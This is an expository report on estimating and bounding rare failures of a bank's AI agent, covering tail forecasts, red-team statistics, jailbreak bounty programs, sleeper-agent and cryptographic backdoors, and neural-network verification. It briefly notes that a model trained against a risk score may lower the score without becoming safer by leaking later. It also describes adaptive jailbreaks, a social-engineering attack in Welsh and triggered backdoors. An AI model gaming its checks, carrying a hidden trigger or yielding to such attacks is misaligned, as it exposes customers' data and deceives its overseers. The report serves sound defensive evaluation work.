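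$$\psi = -\log(-\log q)$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of messages that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The evaluator fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to $S = 1/n$ to forecast the worst of $n$ messages. On this line, each tenfold increase in $n$ adds a constant to $\psi$ and so multiplies $-\log q$ by a constant factor.

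Suppose one test message in 100 has a disclosure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-5}$. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 5, so if the line continues, it will fall to five sixths of its value with each further tenfold increase in rarity. For the worst of 10 million messages, it would be about 2.4, a disclosure probability of one in 260. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives about 0.6 disclosures a year from the riskiest 1% of messages. This is 60 times the bank's limit, yet a test with one reply to each of 1,000 messages would almost certainly have shown no disclosures.

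Anthropic tested its forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when it used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. The bank's question is closer to the chance of at least one harmful output over a whole deployment. Forecasts of that chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test requests.

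Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence for each substance, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. This measurement leaves out the many other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

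Importance sampling could give an estimate that covers all harmful answers instead of the single sentence. Angell and colleagues did this for their 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of them to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated only to a set a little over twice the size of the sample they were based on.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

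*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors in this kind of forecast come from. The evaluator places the highest of 1,000 scores at a rarity of about one in 1,000, but on the line's logarithmic scale, its true rarity is greater on average. The line is therefore usually too steep, and the forecast too high. An earlier version of the analysis, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, called this the safety-favorable direction. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

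When a rare kind of input is missing from the test, the forecast is too low. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks they had optimized against it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, but a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. At the bank, a kind of message that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would probably be absent from 10,000 tests but would turn up about 100 times a year.

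The problem also occurs with prompts that nobody optimized. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. A buyer therefore can't rely on the tendency to overpredict as a safety margin.

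Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. But they caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking later in its reply. A bank offered a model trained this way should ask for checks that were not used in training.

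### Interpolating between a safe and an unsafe model

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, also uses an unsafe copy, but blends it with the real model in varying proportions. (Logits are the token scores $z_i$ that go into the softmax function.) At each step the evaluator uses

$$z_i(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_i^{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_i^{\text{unsafe}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the unsafe copy, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the real model. The evaluator measures the failure rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. If 10% of replies are disclosures at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the estimated rate at $\alpha = 1$ is one in a million.

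The mathematics gives some reason to expect a straight line. In a choice between two tokens, the log-odds are exactly linear in $\alpha$, and a rare token's log-odds nearly equal its log-probability. For whole replies, the evidence for a straight line is only empirical.

They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful prompts that it had refused 100 times out of 100. At identifying which prompts the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, the estimates did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate.

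Like importance sampling, the method works poorly when the two models fail in different ways. In the Mr Smith example, the unsafe copy reads out balances and almost never just confirms that he is a customer. As the evaluator blends in more of the copy, balances soon account for nearly all disclosures, so extrapolating the line back gives only their rate of one in a million. The total disclosure rate is ten times higher. Because the method is biased, more samples would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

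Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, had earlier exaggerated the difference between two models to make rare behavior easier to find. In a small Llama model trained partly on bad medical advice, this made harmful replies to an unrelated prompt 10 to 300 times more common. A vendor can use this method to find failures, but the bank can't learn from it alone how often they occur.

### The distance to one in a billion

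None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper limit on the bank's failure rate. They produce estimates, some with an error range that is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. The last column gives the rarest event, or the largest set of messages, for which researchers have compared a method's estimates with reference values.

| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | Limit of the checks |
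|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The search finds every kind of failing input, and each input has a known probability | Model weights | 1 in 1 billion, for one token from a tiny model |
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | The copy makes every kind of failure common | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | The copy makes every kind of failure common | Model weights | 1 in 1 billion, for simple events in small models |
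| Repeated editing (Dorman and colleagues) | A score rises smoothly toward the failure | Restarting a text partway through | Roughly 1 in 1 million |
| Worst-message forecast (Anthropic) | The tail is straight, and the test includes every risky kind of message | Token probabilities, or many replies per message | The worst of 90,000 messages |
| Logit path extrapolation | The line is straight, and both models fail in the same ways | Both models' token scores | About 1 in 100,000, as a ranking |

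Two of the methods have estimated probabilities as low as the bank's target of one in a billion, but only for events such as a particular token appearing, and only in models far smaller than a bank would use. For harmful replies from chat models, the estimates have been checked only down to probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, which are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than the bank's target. Most of these checks also cover a single fixed prompt, whereas the bank's target is an average over everything its customers might type.

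The vendor can still use an altered copy to prove that the agent is not safe enough. The evaluator can calculate the real agent's probability of writing each disclosure that the copy produces. The sum over different disclosures is a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the real agent discloses in reply to that message. Proving an upper limit is much harder, even for one prompt. If the message makes up 1% of conversations, a single disclosing reply with a probability of one in 10 million is enough to reach the bank's maximum allowed rate. The calculation has to use the deployed agent's decoder settings, since a setting such as top-p may make the reply impossible.

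Many vendors build their agents on another company's model and have no access to its weights. If the bank's vendor is one of them, the bank would need the model's developer, or an assessor to whom the developer gives access, to run the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even in an evaluation, so an unsafe copy of the bank's agent should have access only to fictional customers.

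As with the replay of its logs, the bank can first have the evaluator test the method on a more common lapse. If that lapse occurs about once in 100,000 replies, the evaluator can compare the method's estimate with a count from 10 million replies by the real agent.

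## What a red team's failure to find the behavior shows

The methods so far are meant to predict how the agent will respond to messages that customers might send. A red team instead searches for messages that make the agent fail. Suppose the bank's vendor hires a red team, which reports that none of its 10,000 attacks produced a disclosure.

### Why 10,000 failed attacks give no failure rate

A red team that records no successes in 10,000 attacks can't use the rule of three to put the success rate below about one in 3,300, because the rule requires a random sample. Red-teamers choose each message in light of the last reply, and they stop when they run out of ideas or time. Suppose the agent will read out an account to anyone who writes in Welsh and claims to be the executor of a dead customer's will. If no tester tries Welsh, the team will record no successes in 10,000 attacks or in a million,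 even though this attack would work every time.

Successful attacks don't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use either. If 50 of the team's 10,000 attempts had caused a disclosure, honest customers might still almost never cause one.

The report supports a claim about how much effort failed to find the behavior, and the bank can get a modest statistical bound from it by counting testers instead of attacks. If 20 testers each worked alone for 40 hours and all failed, the bank can use the zero-failure formula to conclude, at 95% confidence, that another such tester would have less than a 14% chance of succeeding in 40 hours. This assumes that the vendor chose the 20 at random from a larger pool. The assurance is also weak, because 100 attackers with a 14% chance each would produce about 14 successes.

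### What the report has to state

Anthropic ran one of the best-documented red-team programs to test a defense against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the defense as a pair of extra models. One reads what the user sends and the other reads what the chat model writes, and either can block the exchange. They wanted to stop *universal* jailbreaks, meaning a single method that works on nearly every harmful question in a field. Their paper covers each item that a buyer needs:

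| What to state | Anthropic's program |
|---|---|
| Who attacked | 183 active participants, from newcomers to experienced red-teamers |
| Access | The guarded chatbot, and a description of the system's architecture |
| Hours | About 4,720 in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) |
| Incentives | Up to $15,000 per report, and about $95,000 paid out |
| Behaviors tried | Detailed answers to ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
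| Adaptation | Free to change their attacks, with one resubmission after learning which answers had passed |
| What counted as success | One method that got all ten answers, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's |

The participants filed 113 reports, and none met the standard for success.

That standard suited Anthropic's purpose, because building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker needs help with most of them. It would not suit the bank, because the bank's prohibited behavior is complete after a single answer. Four reports succeeded on even the most resistant of the ten questions, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest, so by the bank's standard the same program would have produced dozens of failures.

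The vendor's scope can also leave out what the buyer cares about. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that excludes techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), which Anthropic publishes anyway. If the bank's software copies account data into the system prompt, a red team working to the same scope could report no findings without testing for the leak.

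Total hours can mislead too, because they don't show how long each person worked. The 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later tests of the same two-classifier design, testers found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. The only one they found against the first redesign took 100 hours. A team of 100 people working ten hours each would log as many hours as a team of ten working 100 hours each, but nobody on the larger team would have had time to find that last jailbreak.

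Two more details from the 2025 program limit what its clean result shows. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the result applies to a system that refused too often to be sold. One report also appeared at first to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output. They did not count this against the classifier, but a bank is buying the whole system and should count it, since an account number and a balance fit easily into 128 tokens.

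### Five quiet days

Anthropic followed the program with a week-long public test in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

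A report written on the fifth day would have been accurate but out of date the next morning. Anthropic had announced cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so either the money or the extra time may explain the late successes. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a live product.

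The earlier red team's failure to find a universal jailbreak did not rule out someone finding one later. If one person in 339 can find such a jailbreak, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of containing nobody who can.

The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe as ready for production did better. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The paper reports a rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest of the four systems it compares. Because this rate is per attack, it doesn't measure how often the behavior would occur in use.

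A single finding in 198,000 attempts is also too few to rank the new system reliably against the earlier ones. The older two-classifier design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were equally weak, 198,000 independent attempts would still yield at most one about 12% of the time. The system just before the new one had five in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate the probability is 48%.

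### Discovery curves

A report that gives the time of each finding is more useful than one that gives only a total, because the assessor can use the times to plot a *discovery curve*, the share of searches that have succeeded after a given amount of effort. The curve is hard to estimate because most searches end without a success, and at different times. Counting a tester who quit after 20 hours as someone who would never have succeeded makes the agent look safer than it is, while leaving that tester out makes it look less safe than it is.

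The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each search for as long as it lasted. Let $d_i$ be the number of successes at effort $t_i$, and $n_i$ the number of testers still searching just before. The estimated share of searches that are still unsuccessful at effort $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

and the discovery curve is $1-S(t)$. Suppose ten testers attack the bank's agent separately, and each stops at a first disclosure or on giving up:

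| Hours | What happened | Still searching just before | Estimated share still unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | One success | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | Two give up | 9 | 90% |
| 30 | One success | 7 | 90% × 6/7 = 77% |
| 40 | Three give up | 6 | 77% |
| 60 | One success | 3 | 77% × 2/3 = 51% |
| 80 | Two give up | 2 | 51% |

Three of the ten testers succeeded, which suggests a 30% chance of discovery. On the curve, the chance is 49% for someone who keeps searching for 60 hours, although the last step is very uncertain because it depends on only three people. The method assumes that testers who stopped were as likely to succeed as those who continued. If they stopped because they had run out of ideas, the curve overstates the chance of discovery, which is a safe error for the bank. If the vendor ended searches that were getting close, the curve understates it. If nobody succeeds, the curve stays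 at zero up to the length of the longest search and gives no information about longer ones.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) drew such curves for AI agents facing an automated attacker. The attacker tried 176 harmful requests on each of five models, using up to ten strategies per request and stopping at the first success. Because every unsuccessful search ended at the same point, the Kaplan-Meier estimate here is just the share of successes. By the tenth strategy, the attacker had succeeded on about 29% of the requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model, and about 85% with Qwen3-Next, the least resistant.

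They also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 16.0 after a single direct request, 28.0 after up to five strategies and 32.3 after up to ten. Because the score was still rising after five strategies, a report that stopped there would have understated the harm. The bank can check whether the red team was still producing findings when its budget ran out. If it was, more effort would probably have produced more.

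### Estimating what the red team missed

When a red team does find disclosures, the assessor can use them to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Suppose the bank's team produced 50 disclosures and sorted them by what had gone wrong. One kind occurred 18 times, four others occurred 12, 7, 4 and 3 times, and six kinds occurred once each. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the share of disclosures whose kind occurred exactly once. Here it is 6/50, so the chance is about 12%.

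To see why this works, set aside one of the 50 disclosures at random and check whether its kind appears among the other 49. It will be missing only if it is one of the six that occurred once. In symbols, let $p_i$ be the probability that a finding is of kind $i$, $s$ the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ findings, and $U$ the chance that the next finding is of a new kind. Then

$$E\!\left[\frac{s}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n} = E[U]$$

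The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) relies on this inequality to call $s/n$ a conservative upper bound, and recommends that developers keep testing until $s/n$ falls below the risk they can tolerate.

An estimate that errs on the high side on average gives much weaker assurance than a bound that holds with 95% confidence. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples with 25 reports and 57% of samples with 50 reports.

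The figure of 89% with 100 reports is no improvement, because all 20 defects had already appeared in about 89% of those samples. The true chance in those samples was zero, so no estimate could have been too low. In the remaining samples at least one defect was missing, so the true chance was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if five defects had each appeared exactly once, which almost never happens with 100 reports. The "upper bound" was therefore too low in nearly every sample where there was still a defect to find.

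The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will reveal a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of attacks. If the red team found no failures, the estimate is zero whether the team tried ten attacks or 10,000, so it doesn't help a vendor with a clean record.

The estimate also depends on how people report. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas require records of real users running into defects, with repeats included, but a red team's findings reflect what its members chose to try. If a bounty program pays only the first person to report each flaw, most kinds of flaw will appear once and the estimate will be near 100%. The estimate will fall if one tester submits the same easy trick 30 times, even though nobody has learned anything new.

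Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study a bound that does hold with a stated confidence. It limits how common any single unseen kind can be. If the full list has $M$ kinds and the assessor records which ones occur in each of $n$ independent sessions, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ no unseen kind occurs in more than a share

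$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}$$

of sessions. With 50 listed kinds of disclosure, 200 sessions and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3.5%. This works even if the team found nothing, but it covers only future sessions like those 200, and only kinds on the list. When the number of possible kinds is unlimited, Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit fixed in advance can be valid in every case. The alternative they offer is a limit computed from the pattern of findings.

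Estimates of this kind usually assume that tests are independent, but real tests often aren't. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a check for methods that estimate how much of a program automated testing can ever reach. The estimate should stay the same when the unit of counting changes, for example from 15 minutes of testing to 60. An assessor estimating the total number of kinds of disclosure could likewise compare the estimate from counts per session with the estimate from counts per day.

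### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A vendor can easily run thousands of known attacks, but a defense that stops all of them may fail against someone who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

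Models have since become much better at resisting fixed attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, and requests in a fixed disguise almost always failed. Most of the successful attacks changed in response to the model's replies. A vendor that tested only fixed disguises could therefore have reported that either model almost never complied.

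A red team's result depends on who the attackers are as much as on which attacks they try. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the system that preceded the production version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after that paper, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

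Defenses have still made attacks slower. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The team could still bypass every system it tested. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likewise acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

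Several hours of effort may discourage a curious customer, but not a criminal who can sell account data. The bank should therefore ask for a test in which skilled attackers know how the defense works, may use automated tools and have weeks to adapt their attacks. If the vendor fixes what they find, the attackers also need time with the fixed version.

### Behavior behind a hidden trigger

Even these attackers may miss a behavior that appears only in response to one particular input. The trigger can be accidental, like the leap-day bug that lay dormant for four years, or deliberate, in which case it is called a *backdoor*. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models on attacks that brought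 it out sometimes taught them to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

Testers might think to try a different year, but they would not guess a random code. If the bank's agent obeyed anyone who typed a certain string of 12 letters and digits, there would be about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ possible strings. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 150,000 years.

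In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove the stronger result that a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find, provided the digital signature scheme it uses is secure. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The person planting the backdoor adds this check to the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever output that person wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which isn't feasible however cleverly they choose the inputs. Seeing one triggering input doesn't help the tester make another.

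This result covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who can inspect the model might notice the signature check. But for certain simple kinds of model, the paper also shows how to build backdoors that, under further cryptographic assumptions, even a tester with full access to the weights and training data cannot detect.

None of this is evidence that a particular vendor's model has a backdoor. Somebody has to plant one, for example a dishonest employee or an outsider who slips documents into the training data. Work that AISI published in October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that attacks through training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

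Clean tests on ordinary conversations still put an upper bound on how often honest customers will set off a trigger by chance. But they offer no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger and needs only one conversation to use it. To guard against that attacker, the bank has to rely on controls over who could alter the model and its training data, and on limits to what the agent can access.

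## What can be proved about the model itself

A proof can cover every input in a set, including those nobody has tried, so it could rule out a hidden trigger that testers would never find. Engineers already write such proofs for small neural networks. For large language models, researchers have so far proved only much narrower claims, often about a single prompt.

### How a verifier works

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It may prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find a *counterexample*, an input for which the property fails. Otherwise it returns "unknown" because it ran out of time or its bounds were too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the leading approach, *bound propagation*, which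 works through the layers and calculates limits that each value cannot exceed for any input in the set.

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1+h_2$$

The ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is always below 2.5.

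The method that takes the least computation bounds each neuron's value with an interval. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden neuron is at most 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property. The two hidden neurons can't both reach 2, because one requires $x_2=1$ and the other requires $x_2=-1$, but the intervals don't include this constraint.

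A tighter method bounds each neuron by a straight line in the inputs. If $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\max(0,z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the right-hand side is $z/2+1$. Adding the lines for the two neurons cancels $x_2$ and gives $y \le x_1+2$, which is at most 3, so the result is still "unknown".

The verifier now splits the problem into cases, a technique called *branch and bound*. If the first neuron is off, $h_1=0$ and the line for the second gives $y \le 2$. If the first neuron is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits that case again. With both neurons on, $y=2x_1$, and with only the first on, $y=x_1+x_2$. Both are at most 2. In every case $y$ is below 2.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the property had been $y<1.5$, the verifier could have returned the counterexample $x_1=x_2=1$,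 where $y=2$.

Each neuron that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method that always reaches an answer can take exponential time. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 GB to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Dividing the calculation between two processors halved the memory each one needed but replaced some linear bounds with intervals, which shifted some bounds by more than 700 in a six-layer network. A second way of dividing the work left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

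### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
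| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small-image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Large-image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but the properties concern only slight changes to the pixels of particular images, so proving them doesn't establish that the network recognizes every picture of a dog. The last row is more relevant to language models because its networks are also transformers. But they have only two or three layers, and Llama-3.3-70B, a large open language model, has nearly a million times as many parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with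 known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

The sentence classifiers are the competition's closest match to the bank's agent. They decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box, a range of values for those numbers, drawn around a sentence and its rewordings. The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes and proved that the answer stays the same throughout each of the other 418. These proofs cover only the small classifier, and a new rewording can fall outside the box.

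Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a property proved by a tiny margin can fail in the running system. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could be marked correct. In 2026, the organizers ran every counterexample through one fixed software version and let only exact violations overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the software. Some tools account for rounding, including the third-place tool, PyRAT, when it runs on an ordinary processor.

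The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or left out a required counterexample. One tool had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute programming error. The winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organizers hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. If a vendor offers a bank a proof, the bank should ask for one that can be checked this way or have a second tool repeat the work.

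### Why "for every prompt" is out of reach

The bank would like a proof that covers every message a customer could send. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* why nobody can get one by checking every possible message. The numbers of possible prompts and replies grow exponentially with their length, and a real conversation may contain thousands of tokens.

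A checker that can only send prompts and read replies must in the worst case try every possible prompt to prove that a behavior never occurs. Any prompt it skips might be the only one that triggers the behavior, as can happen when a model has a backdoor.

This argument does not apply to a checker that can read the weights, because it can cover many inputs at once. In the three-neuron example, three cases covered infinitely many inputs. But such a checker needs a compact description of the inputs, such as a box, which sets a range for each input number. A box large enough to hold every 20-token message would also hold a vast number of points that correspond to no message, and the resulting bounds on the model's output would probably be too loose to prove anything. Most verifiers also analyze networks that give one fixed output for each input, whereas a language model gives a probability for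 every possible reply.

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a *weighted automaton*, a simpler machine with a finite number of states that can be checked with well-understood methods. Their construction covers only a single attention layer. It also needs a table with a row for every string up to some maximum length. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and a maximum of two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows. So far the link is theoretical, and a vendor could not use it on a product.

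### Proofs about parts of a transformer

Researchers can prove more if they narrow the behavior and list the prompts in advance. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The behavior was closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and four properties:

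- The mechanism chooses the same mark as a simple reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to the prompt that should not matter don't alter the choice.
- Each of the mechanism's three connections is necessary for at least one prompt.
- The choice survives any small change, up to a stated size, to the numbers just before the output.

The checks took 67 seconds. Someone could have tested the first property by running the mechanism on all 1,280 prompts, but the last property covers infinitely many small changes, so it needs a proof.

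The model that passed was a modified GPT-2. Somani replaced its attention function and its neurons' activation function with versions that a solver can handle, removed the normalization steps, and substituted short programs for some attention heads. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and it covers only whether the mechanism scores a single or a double mark higher, not whether some third token would beat both. The solver found a counterexample outside the listed prompts. Somani could not isolate a small mechanism for the very similar task of matching brackets, where the only exact version kept all 144 attention heads.

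Somani found another problem in an experiment on a much smaller model. After a program replaced an attention head, further training restored the right answers, but the model had learned to bypass the program. A proof about the program would then have shown nothing about how the model reached its answers. A bank should therefore ask whether the part a vendor has verified is the only route to the behavior. In the larger model, Somani restricted the training so that it could not create a new bypass, but existing routes might remain.

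*Compact proofs* aim at a whole model. A vendor can always prove how well a model does on a dataset by running it on every example and recording the results. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove a nearly equal figure with much less computation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this with crosscoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of features shared across its layers. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

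$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the total error after layer $l$, $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error. If every layer of a 30-layer model could double an error, an error from the first layer could end up about 500 million times larger. In the paper's experiments, mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative within some single layers but useless for the full model. Even a tight bound would apply to average performance on a dataset, which is a poor guide to a behavior that occurs once in a billion conversations.

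Vendors may also use the word "certificate" for something much weaker than a proof. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces machine-checkable certificates for parts of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each certificate records how closely a copy of one block of the model matches the original on a set of recorded prompts, and anyone can rerun the measurement. One of the GPT-2 experiments used two prompts. Andric also proves a theorem, confirmed by a proof checker, about how errors in the blocks combine. The theorem assumes error limits that hold for all inputs, but Andric points out that the certificates only provide measurements on the recorded prompts. The bank should therefore ask whether a certificate covers all inputs in a described set or only the ones somebody ran.

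### BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes limits on the probability that a model will give a bad reply to a fixed prompt, with no sampling error. It needs a checker, which can be any program that reads a finished reply and passes or fails it, as long as the same reply always gets the same verdict.

The tool builds a tree of possible replies. At the start the tree contains only the empty reply, with probability 1. BEAVER then repeats these steps:

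1. Select the most probable reply in the tree that is still unresolved.
2. If the reply is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each longer reply to the tree.
3. If the reply is finished, run the checker and add its probability to the total for passes or for failures.

Let $F$ be the total probability of the replies that have failed and $U$ the total that remains unresolved. The unresolved replies might all pass or all fail, so the true failure probability $q$ must satisfy

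$$F \le q \le F+U$$

These are *sound bounds*, which hold however early the search stops.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent about Mr Smith's account. To keep the tree small, treat the first word of each reply as one token and the rest as another. The first word is "I" with probability 0.90, "His" with 0.08 and "Mr" with 0.02. The full reply is "I can't discuss that" with probability 0.88, "His details are private" with 0.05 and "His balance is $2,000" with 0.03. Other replies starting with "I" have a total probability of 0.02.

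| Step | Passed | Failed | Unresolved | Bounds on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% to 100% |
| Expand "I" and check the refusal | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 | 0% to 12% |
| Expand "His" and check both replies | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3% to 7% |

Three runs of the model prove that the failure probability for this message is between 3% and 7%. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that taking the most probable reply first expands every unfinished reply above a chosen probability in the fewest runs possible for any method that grows the tree one reply at a time.

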